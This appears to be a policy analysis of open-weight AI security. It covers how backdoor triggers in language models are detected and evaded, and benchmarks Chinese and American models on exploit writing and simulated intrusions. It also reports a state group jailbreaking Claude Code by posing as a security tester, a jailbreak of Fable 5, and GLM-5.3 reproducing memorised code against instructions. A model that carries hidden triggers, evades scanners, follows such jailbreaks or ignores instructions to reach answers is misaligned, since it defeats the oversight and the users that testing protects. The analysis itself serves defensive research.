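Some planted triggers are less precise than their makers intended, which makes them easier for testers to find. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger also set off the harmful behaviour, and that the word's position in the prompt hardly mattered. But a careful attacker can train the model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger.

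### Looking for the trigger inside the model

Because guessing works so poorly, researchers have tried to recover the trigger from the model itself. Microsoft's scanner, called Trigger in the Haystack, works because models memorise some of their training data. It has the model generate text freely, looks for recurring fragments that may come from the poisoned examples, and ranks them by how strangely the model reacts to them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models whose trigger produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also found a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models with triggers for insecure code, the case that worries governments most.

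These are good results on fairly small models. The largest had 14 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 200 times as many. Thirteen clean models are also too few to estimate the false alarm rate well, since a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still flag none of the thirteen about a quarter of the time.

The approach depends on the trigger appearing in text the model generates freely, and sometimes it barely does. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a planted behaviour that appeared when a user sounded obsessed with a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 freely generated texts related to the subject, and that text, a question about a Harry Potter title, would not have triggered the behaviour.

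Another method examines the model's weights without running it. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), which tested two very small models, a statistical rule picked out a word fragment from the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary cases. It succeeded in 0 of 16 cases when the attacker knew about the rule and trained the model to evade it. The researchers tried the easiest evasion, filling part of the model with noise, in eight models, and the trigger still worked every time. A government laboratory planting a trigger would presumably know about the rule too.

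A defender can also monitor a model for signs that it is about to misbehave. In models that researchers had deliberately sabotaged, simple detectors that read internal activity spotted imminent misbehaviour with very high accuracy, without information about the trigger. This only works for someone who runs the weights and can inspect the model's internal activity, so in this respect a downloaded Chinese model is easier to police than a hosted model from any country.

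### What a clean record is worth

No public evidence shows that anyone deliberately planted a trigger in a model released by a Chinese developer. CrowdStrike thought intent was unlikely, Booz Allen had no proof of it, and the Qwen upload did not establish a transfer or a backdoor.

How reassuring this is depends on how likely the tests were to find a trigger. Suppose an official starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that a given model contains one. If p is that starting belief and d is the chance that the test would catch a real trigger, then after a clean result the official should believe

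p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

With 10,000 random prompts, d is about 1 per cent, and the official's estimate falls only from 10 per cent to 9.9. With a scanner that catches 36 in 41, the estimate falls to about 1.3 per cent. That would be a reason for confidence if the scanner worked as well on a model of Kimi K3's size and against an attacker trying to beat it, but neither has been shown.

A model's country of origin affects only the starting figure in this calculation. An official who distrusts the Chinese government will start with a higher figure for Alibaba than for Meta, and may be right to, given what Chinese law allows the state to demand. An Indian ministry might start with similar figures for both. These figures are judgments about governments and companies, and no experiment on a model has measured them.

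## How capable foreign models are at cyberattack

Hacking skill is much easier to test for than a hidden trigger, because the tester can see whether an attack worked. In July 2026 the British and American government institutes found that the best Chinese models were well behind the best American ones. A month later Z.ai announced a model that closed much of the gap in writing exploits, but not in carrying out a whole intrusion.

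### What the tests measure

The simplest tests are isolated tasks, such as finding the flaw in one program or breaking one weak piece of encryption. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a set of 70, sorted by the experience a person would need. Someone with a technical background but little security training could do 18, while only 8 call for an expert with ten years in the field. The model gets five attempts at each task. Such tests produce reliable statistics, but every task has a solution, whereas a real attacker can't know in advance whether there is anything to find.

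ExploitBench, built at Carnegie Mellon University, tests how well AI models write exploits. It uses 41 real flaws discovered since 2023 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. According to CAISI, the model receives a flawed version of V8 and the patch that fixed it, so it does not have to find the flaw. It then builds the most powerful exploit it can and earns credit for up to 16 milestones, from crashing the program to "arbitrary code execution", which lets an attacker run any instructions. The score is the share of milestones reached. ExploitBench covers only one piece of software and doesn't test whether the model could get its exploit to a victim.

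Cyber ranges test a model on a whole intrusion. Both institutes use a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, and the builders made sure that the attack can be completed. Nobody defends the network, and the model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm, whereas a real intruder who did so might be thrown out within minutes. A success therefore shows what a model could do to a company that doesn't monitor its network.

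All of these tests measure a model working alone. A skilled criminal who used the same model as an assistant, and took over when it got stuck, could presumably get further.

### The results of July 2026

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. Kimi scored 32.2 per cent on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. That is about 5 of the 16 milestones per flaw for Kimi and 12 for the American models. Kimi did not achieve full code execution, the top of the scale, on any of the 41 tasks, while the American models achieved it on 20 on average. All of Kimi's score came from partial progress, which is useful to a human expert who can complete the exploit but much less useful to an amateur.

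On The Last Ones, Kimi reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi completed the attack in one run out of ten, and the two best American models completed it in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone gave it access and told it to.

Ten runs are too few to say how often Kimi would succeed. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. But even a low rate could be useful to a criminal who doesn't care which company he robs. If the true rate were 10 per cent and he attacked 20 networks as weak as the simulated one, his chance of completing at least one attack would be

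1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

or 88 per cent. A spy who needs to get into one particular ministry can't spread his attempts in this way, and each failure might alert the ministry.

The institutes turned off the American developers' external filters for these tests to measure the most that each model could do. Ordinary customers get the models with the filters on. The scores are therefore a better measure of what American and Chinese developers can build than of what a criminal can use. An attacker blocked by the American filters may get more use from a weaker model that helps, as Kimi did, than from a stronger one that refuses.

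Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, was the strongest open-weight model before Kimi K3. CAISI judged its cyber ability similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. In the joint assessment, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of the simulated attack on average and scored 24.4 per cent on ExploitBench. CAISI had earlier measured its ExploitBench score at 21.4 per cent, so differences of two or three points between reports mean little.

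GLM-5.2 looked much stronger at finding flaws. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, says that tests by the security company Semgrep and reporting in the Wall Street Journal both put it in roughly the same range as Anthropic's restricted Mythos model at targeted bug-finding. But in CAISI's tests on ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent, well over twice GLM-5.2's score. Someone who read only the bug-finding results could have concluded in July that China had caught up.

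The best-known figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from a general assessment that covered several fields, including mathematics and science. CAISI tested the model in April and found it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. V4 Pro did better on AISI's isolated cyber tasks, where it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a model only five months older. It did worse on the simulated network, where it got less far than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had not been among the best at cyber work even when it was new.

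V4 Pro's advantage is its price. AISI calculated that a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. At those prices, $1,000 would buy about 840 runs with V4 Pro and fewer than 12 with Opus. Extra runs don't help with a task the model can never do, but many real targets are easy. V4 Pro cost 28 cents per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on isolated tasks that both solved every time.

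### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published its weights about two weeks later. The reporters Baptista and Chen give the company's scores for GLM-5.3 alongside those of Mythos 5, a version of Anthropic's Fable 5 that lacks the cyber safeguards and is open only to vetted organisations. GLM-5.3 was level with Mythos 5 at finding and confirming flaws, scoring 84.5 per cent on CyberGym against 83.8. It was well behind at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench against 78.0.

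In a separate timed test of exploit writing, the gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 widened when both had more time. GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. GLM-5.3 seems to complete the easier exploits fairly quickly but then run out of tasks it can do.

The model that caused alarm in the spring was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, before Mythos 5. GLM-5.3's 54.4 per cent is close to the 57.2 per cent that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview.

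| Model | Developer | ExploitBench score | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 24.4% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 32.2% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 57.2% | CAISI |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 78.0% | Z.ai |

Anthropic ran its own tests of GLM-5.3 and found that it had reached the level of Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues wrote on 29 September that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived" within attackers' reach. They also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the test, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on.

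Anthropic has a commercial interest in such a finding, but governments reached similar conclusions. CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in a 17 September assessment that Fasano and colleagues cite. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

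The same doubling appears in Z.ai's figures, over only two months. KrASIA reports that Z.ai achieved it without changing the base model. The improvement came from more reinforcement learning in longer and more varied programming environments. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another laboratory with enough computing power and skill could have trained them further in a similar way. A test of a published model on release day therefore measures the least that people will be able to do with it, and later training may take it well beyond that.

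The Decoder offered an explanation for Kimi K3's weak exploit scores. American officials allege that Moonshot trained Kimi on the answers of Anthropic's Fable model. If so, Kimi would have picked up general knowledge and programming but seen little exploit writing, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. The theory fits Kimi's scores, although Moonshot may instead have put less effort into training Kimi for such tasks. If the theory is right, the filters slowed one competitor down, but GLM-5.3 suggests that a laboratory can fill the gap with its own reinforcement learning.

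Later results show that GLM-5.3's skill at exploits carries over only partly to long attacks. In October the security research company Irregular tested it on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, each with many steps that depended on earlier ones. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. It could recover from failed approaches and coordinate work across several machines. But AsiaOne notes that it still trails the leading models.

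Irregular also found a reason to distrust some bug-finding scores. Its researchers planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs they examined, the model drew on its memory of the code. It repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when told not to. A model that has memorised the original program can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions. This wouldn't help it find a flaw that was already in the original, which is the kind a real attacker looks for.

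Memory did not account for every success, since in some runs the model had already found the flaw and used the remembered code only as support. Irregular had also seen closed models use remembered code, so memory may inflate both American and Chinese scores. This is less of a problem in exploit tests such as ExploitBench because the model is given the flaw at the start.

### Why estimates of the lag differ

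Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight model, then counting the months between their releases. AISI did this in July 2026 and put the leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks. In its internal tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. But the result depends heavily on the test, even for a single model.

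| Model | Test | Closed model used for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, isolated cyber tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber tests combined | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all fields combined | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, isolated cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
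| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, simulated network | Sonnet 4.5, which did better | Over 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, all fields combined | Leading US models | About 8 months |

Both models trail by more on the simulated network than on isolated tasks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether such a model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or loses track of a long plan. If planning is the problem, attackers might be able to fix it by writing better software around the model, without changing its weights. AISI relies less on the network results because it has far fewer simulated networks than isolated tasks. It also thinks its tests slightly underestimate open-weight models, since it made no special effort to improve their performance.

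GLM-5.3 also lags closed models by less on exploits than on long attacks. It came close to Mythos Preview's exploit score four months after Anthropic announced that model. On long attacks, Irregular had seen the same kind of progress begin in closed models with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3. The four-month lag matters more for the risk that skilled criminals will have a steady supply of exploits, and the eight-month lag for the risk that unskilled people will leave the whole intrusion to an agent.

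Easy tests also make the lag look too short, because they can't separate models that all score near the maximum. According to the research group Epoch AI, this happened in April with GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Both scored near the maximum on many of the benchmarks used to compare them, which hid Mythos Preview's large lead at exploits. Anthropic had the same problem when it released Mythos Preview, because no public exploit test was hard enough. ExploitBench and a similar test, ExploitGym, appeared soon afterwards. The choice of test can change which model ranks higher. In CAISI's scores, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview by 70.5 per cent to 65.6 on a set of security puzzles, but lost by 40.7 to 57.2 on ExploitBench.

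CAISI combines several tests to avoid depending on any one of them. Its method, item response theory, comes from school examinations and estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point advantage means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves half of a set of tasks, its odds are 1 to 1, and a model 400 points above it would have odds of 10 to 1 and solve about 91 per cent. The institutes had only ExploitBench results for Kimi K3, so their estimate of its overall cyber ability is unusually uncertain.

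The measured lag also depends on the date, because it grows by a month every month until a new open-weight model comes out, then falls suddenly. On 13 August the best open-weight score on ExploitBench was Kimi K3's, which was still below that of GPT-5.5 from April. A day later Z.ai reported a score for GLM-5.3 well above GPT-5.5's. In June Andrew Strait, a senior official at AISI, had said that open models might be only five to seven months behind (Figueiredo 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). With that lag, open models would match Mythos Preview between September and November. GLM-5.3 matched it at exploit writing slightly before then.

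The lag also depends on which dates are compared. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights, so the lag between the two models' announcements is a little shorter than the nearly five months defenders had before anyone could download such a model.

Finally, a lag in months says little about the difference in ability unless we know how fast the leaders are improving. AISI tracks this with a "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model can complete with a given reliability. In November 2025 AISI thought this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months for tasks completed 80 per cent of the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If L is the lag and T the doubling time, the leader can handle tasks longer than the follower's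 by a factor of

2^(L ÷ T)

With a lag of seven months, the leaders' advantage is about 1.8 times if the doubling time is eight months and 2.8 times if it is 4.7 months. At the faster rate, shortening the lag from 6–10 months to 4–7 months would have cut that advantage from roughly 2.4–4.4 times to 1.8–2.8 times. The newest American models then improved even faster than the February estimate projected, so the difference in ability can grow while the lag in months stays the same.

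For defenders, the lag in months matters more than the gap in ability. Once anyone can download a model as good as Mythos Preview, it can exploit the flaws that Mythos Preview could exploit in April, unless someone has repaired them, even if Anthropic has a better model by then.

### Which models attackers have used

The best-documented misuse by a rival state involved an American model. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got Claude to do this by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people stepped in for a few important decisions. The attackers broke into a few of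 the targets.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the group down. It sometimes reported login details that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its results. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025, closed the accounts and warned the affected organisations.

The Chinese group most likely chose Anthropic's model because it was stronger, and accepted the risk of being caught. In AISI's tests at the time, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind, though the group could have run a Chinese model on its own machines without an American company watching. It may have used Chinese models as well, since Anthropic could see only what happened on its own service.

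On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The centre found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but otherwise not new, and it thought good ordinary security would have prevented nearly all of them.

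The rise in attacks began shortly after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, but the timing alone can't show that GLM-5.3 caused it. Attackers who bought stolen access to American models would also have added to it. If the attacks were of familiar kinds, many probably didn't need a model as good as GLM-5.3. Price and the ability to run many attempts at once may have mattered more than the exploit-writing skill that worried governments in the spring.

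In both cases the attackers seem to have chosen models for their capability, cost and availability. Neither case suggests that attackers prefer models from their own country or avoid those from a rival. This evidence is sparse and skewed towards hosted models. Anthropic could describe the 2025 campaign in detail because the group used Claude. If the same group had run Qwen on its own servers, investigators would have had only the traces left on the victims' networks, which might not have revealed which model the group used, or that it used one at all.

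In 2025, a state group that wanted to write exploits had to use a much less capable model to avoid an American provider's monitoring. GLM-5.3 narrows that gap, and the group no longer has to convince a provider that it is testing its own systems. It might still prefer a hosted American model for long intrusions, where open-weight models remain further behind, and use a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 for the work it most wants to hide.

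## Whether one country's restrictions leave a gap that others fill

An American company that tightens access to its own models has less power over a criminal group once that group can download GLM-5.3. Opponents of restrictions argue more generally that if one country bars its companies from developing or releasing models that can write malware, attackers will use another country's models, and so will customers who need a strong model for ordinary work. The country that made the rule, they say, gains little safety, and its defenders lose a tool that attackers still have.

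An article in Just Security makes a mild version of the argument. It accepts that export controls "may buy time" but doubts that they can succeed when developers on every continent publish and adapt weights. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, disagree with a harsher version that they say many in Washington believe. In that version, China will not regulate its AI industry, so American rules would amount to unilateral disarmament.

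The argument works only if all of these are true:

- Another country has a model that can do the same work. A model that finds flaws but can't exploit them is a poor substitute for one that does both.
- That model arrives soon after the restricted one would have.
- Attackers can get hold of it and run it, or use it through a service that does not watch them.
- The other country and its companies do not adopt a similar restriction.

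Attackers and customers also need different substitutes. An attacker wants a model that helps with hacking and leaves no records with a provider. A bank that loses its programming assistant may be satisfied with another American one.

### How much time a restriction buys

As an illustration, suppose that a country withholds a capability for d months, and that a rival publishes a model with the same capability L months after the first country could have released its own. Attackers have to wait until one of these periods ends, so

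protected time = min(d, L)

If a restriction lasts 12 months (d = 12) and a rival's model becomes available after five (L = 5), the restriction protects people for five months. For the other seven, the country's customers and researchers go without the restricted model while attackers use the rival's. Extending the restriction to two years would add no protection, but delaying the rival by a month would add a month of protection.

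This formula assumes that attackers would get the capability on the day of release, which is true for published weights. But attackers get much less from a hosted model with good filters, so withholding such a model altogether adds less protection than the formula implies.

The formula also treats the rival's delay as independent of the restriction, which is wrong if the rival learns by distilling the leader's model. A rival can't distil a model that it can't query. Suppose it needs k months to match the leader by distillation once the model is available, or s months from the start through its own research. Then

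L = min(s, d + k)

If d = 12 and k = 5, a rival that can only distil will publish in month 17, and the restriction protects people for the full 12 months. If the same rival could match the model through its own research in eight months, the protection falls to eight months.

Chinese developers have used both routes, and the evidence on how much they depend on distillation is mixed. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. Yet in July, British testers put the best open-weight models only four to seven months behind. If Liang is right about the computing handicap, Chinese developers may be making up much of the difference by learning from American models. The Decoder gave that explanation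 for Kimi K3, whose weakness at exploits is consistent with training on answers that Anthropic had filtered.

The main evidence that others fill the gap is Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, but GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview's exploit-writing score within about four months, largely through Z.ai's own reinforcement learning. Withholding the leading model did not make the lag much longer, at least for exploit writing.

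Five months can be worth a great deal to defenders if they have the withheld model during that time. Suppose, again as an illustration, that they find a flaw, the software's maker issues a repair, and each month half of the machines still exposed install it. If the repair comes out at the start of the five months, the share still exposed when attackers get their model is

0.5^5 ≈ 0.03

or 3 per cent. If it comes out only a month before, half the machines are still exposed. The early weeks therefore matter most, and a country wastes them if it bars its companies from developing the model at all, because then its defenders have nothing to search with. Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview to trusted defenders first made much better use of the lag than a ban on development would have.

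### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American government unintentionally tested the argument in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), on 9 June the company had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted defenders.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites press reports that an American company took its concerns to senior officials.

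At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could have access to either model. The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, and Anthropic says officials gave the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality immediately, so by midnight it had disabled both models for everyone, though its older models stayed available.

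Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It did not mention Fable 5. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore became available again first, though only to American organisations that the government had approved.

The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The company promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique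 in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter wrongly stops more harmless programming requests than the old one, and sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also checked whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done for the Amazon researchers. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Anthropic names eight models that it tested on the single exploit, and all eight could reproduce it, including Kimi K2.7 and Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. If these results are right, an equivalent was available before the order began, so L and the protected time were both zero.

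Anthropic had a strong interest in that result, and the government has not published its evidence. The comparison also covers only what this one jailbreak revealed. Officials may have feared that a better jailbreak would soon expose the model's other capabilities, and in June no rival had released anything equal to an unfiltered Mythos 5. The order could have delayed that danger by several months, but it lasted less than three weeks.

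The harm to defenders is clearer. The trusted organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to look for flaws lost access to it for two weeks, while would-be attackers could keep using the models that were still available.

### Objections to the order

Lawyers mainly doubted that the government had the power to issue the letter. It relied on a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and on a regulation about exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking skill gave officials a factual basis for worrying about those services. But the firm knows of no precedent for using such grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in every country.

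The harder question is whether a customer who types a request and reads the answer has received an export. American rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a deemed export requires a release of the technology itself, and that a customer of Fable 5 never sees the weights, the design or the source code. The Commerce Department told companies in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

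The government could reply that giving someone access to a model amounts to releasing it, because they can distill it. The Harvard Law Review essay answers by analogy with the deemed export rules. Those rules cover source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, which computers run, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to source code. The analogy is legally sound but less convincing technically, because US agencies say that Chinese companies have distilled American models on an industrial scale. Congress could settle the question by passing the remote access bill.

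Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. The department withdrew the order a week later, which spared Anthropic's customers from its effects but did not settle whether it had been lawful.

R Street argues that export controls work when inspectors can count crates and visit warehouses, and a hosted model has neither. It adds that people can open accounts with an email address and hide their location with cheap software, and that an American could have queried Fable 5 and forwarded the answers abroad without breaking the order. The order could therefore stop honest foreigners more easily than determined ones, unless Anthropic shut the model down for everyone, as it did.

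R Street adds that the government took no action against GPT-5.5, although the same technique worked on it. Ten days before the letter, an executive order had set up a voluntary review of new models and ruled out mandatory licensing.

Graylin and Rosenwasser object that the order locked engineers at American laboratories out of their employers' best models, since up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born. That figure overstates the damage, because many of those people are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover. But Anthropic would still have had to sort its staff by immigration status before letting them work.

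The order did not apply to foreign rivals, so it would have offered little reassurance if one had been about to publish the same capability. Cheung and Wang point out that the US government has no legal tool for controlling published weights. Commerce could therefore do nothing about Kimi K2.7, even though it could shut off Fable 5 in an evening.

### Whether customers switched

If the gap argument is right about customers, some should have moved to foreign models in June. Graylin and Rosenwasser think the market responded immediately. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as a model that no border could cut off. The day after that, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Qwen. Japan's Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that none of these moves was a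 coincidence.

The marketing was surely no coincidence, but large models take time to train, so Z.ai must have had GLM-5.2 nearly ready before Lutnick wrote his letter. The same is probably true of Rio's model. These releases show that suppliers saw an opportunity, but not how many customers adopted their models.

The usage figures are also weak evidence of the June order's effect. On OpenRouter, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that rise must have other causes, such as price, since the order came only in June. Graylin and Rosenwasser also mention that Singapore's national model builds on Qwen, but Cheung and Wang cite a news report of it from January, before the order. Measuring the order's effect would require comparing weekly usage before and after 12 June, ideally for customers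 who had been using Fable 5. No such comparison seems to have been published.

Many customers did not need to switch to non-US models because Anthropic's older models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 still worked. Nineteen days is also a short time to rebuild a product around a new model. A foreign ministry choosing a supplier for the next five years might well give the episode more weight. R Street calls the episode an effective advertisement for countries to develop their own AI. That seems right, but the effect would appear in purchasing decisions over several years.

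There is even less evidence that attackers switched. They had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days, with strong filters in place, so few could have come to rely on it. The episode is a poor test of what would happen if a country withheld a tool that criminals were already using.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The claim that rivals will not restrain themselves is easier to test, because one Chinese company has tried to restrain itself. On 24 October 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had deliberately weakened the model's hacking skill before publishing the weights. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company did not want the published weights to advance the state of the art in hacking.

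Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot's engineers noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as they trained it more. They traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning exercises. They removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained with the security data left in. Each had to attack recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the software's usual protections switched on. Each model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and succeeded only if it could run code of its choice on the target. Within three attempts, the version trained with the security data solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 81.0 per cent for the released model.

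The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 per cent to 19. But a model that can exploit four out of five such flaws is still very useful to an attacker, and K3.1 Pro remained better at this than its predecessor. The result suggests that much of the skill comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep because its customers pay for it.

Others can also restore what Moonshot removed through further training, much as Z.ai roughly doubled GLM's exploit score. Such training costs far more than downloading a model, so the removal may hold back ordinary criminals for longer than it holds back a state.

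In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported independent tests on three new simulated networks that were better protected than the institute's earlier ones. The defences included real-time antivirus software, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. On one network, Doing Life, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Kimi also succeeded once on a harder version. Neither model completed the hardest network.

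A difference of one success in ten attempts is too small to show which model is better. If both models had a one-in-four chance of success on each attempt, their scores would differ by at least one about four times in five if each made ten attempts. It matters more that an open-weight model had reached this level at all, since Kimi K3 had been well behind the best American models in July.

Kimi did not refuse any of the tasks, and the testers did not have to jailbreak or modify it. Each successful attack cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). Moonshot had weakened the model's hacking ability, but evidently not by training it to refuse such tasks.

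AISI tested only the released model, so its results can't confirm how much the removal achieved. Without the removal, Kimi might have beaten Mythos 5, or it might have done about the same, since Moonshot measured single exploits and AISI measured long intrusions.

The results are consistent with Moonshot's principle. Mythos 5 came out in June and was no longer Anthropic's best model, so K3.1 Pro did not go beyond what closed models could already do. But Anthropic had allowed only vetted organisations to use Mythos 5, while anyone can download Kimi. Moonshot's principle considers only what existing models can do, regardless of who may use them. A developer that follows it will stay behind the American leaders but can publish almost all of their capabilities within a few months.

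The timing closely matches the earlier illustration. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot planned to publish Kimi's weights by 4 November, a little under five months later. AISI concludes that the gap between open and closed models has stayed roughly the same since July. On this evidence, Moonshot's restraint did not noticeably lengthen the lag.

### Beijing's debate over open weights

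Moonshot acted while its government was considering stricter measures. In early July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Cheung and Wang report that officials also suggested treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) describes the plan for export controls as mirroring the previous month's American order. If that is right, Washington's restriction may have encouraged a Chinese one, the opposite of what the gap argument predicts.

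Chinese legal scholars had been working on detailed schemes for controlling AI models for some time. At a meeting held by the Supreme People's Court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers would only have to register basic models, while advanced ones would need a security assessment and face export controls. The most sensitive models would normally stay unpublished. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could be used to find weaknesses in computer systems. A strict reading of her rule would have barred the publication of GLM-5.3 and both of Moonshot's recent models.

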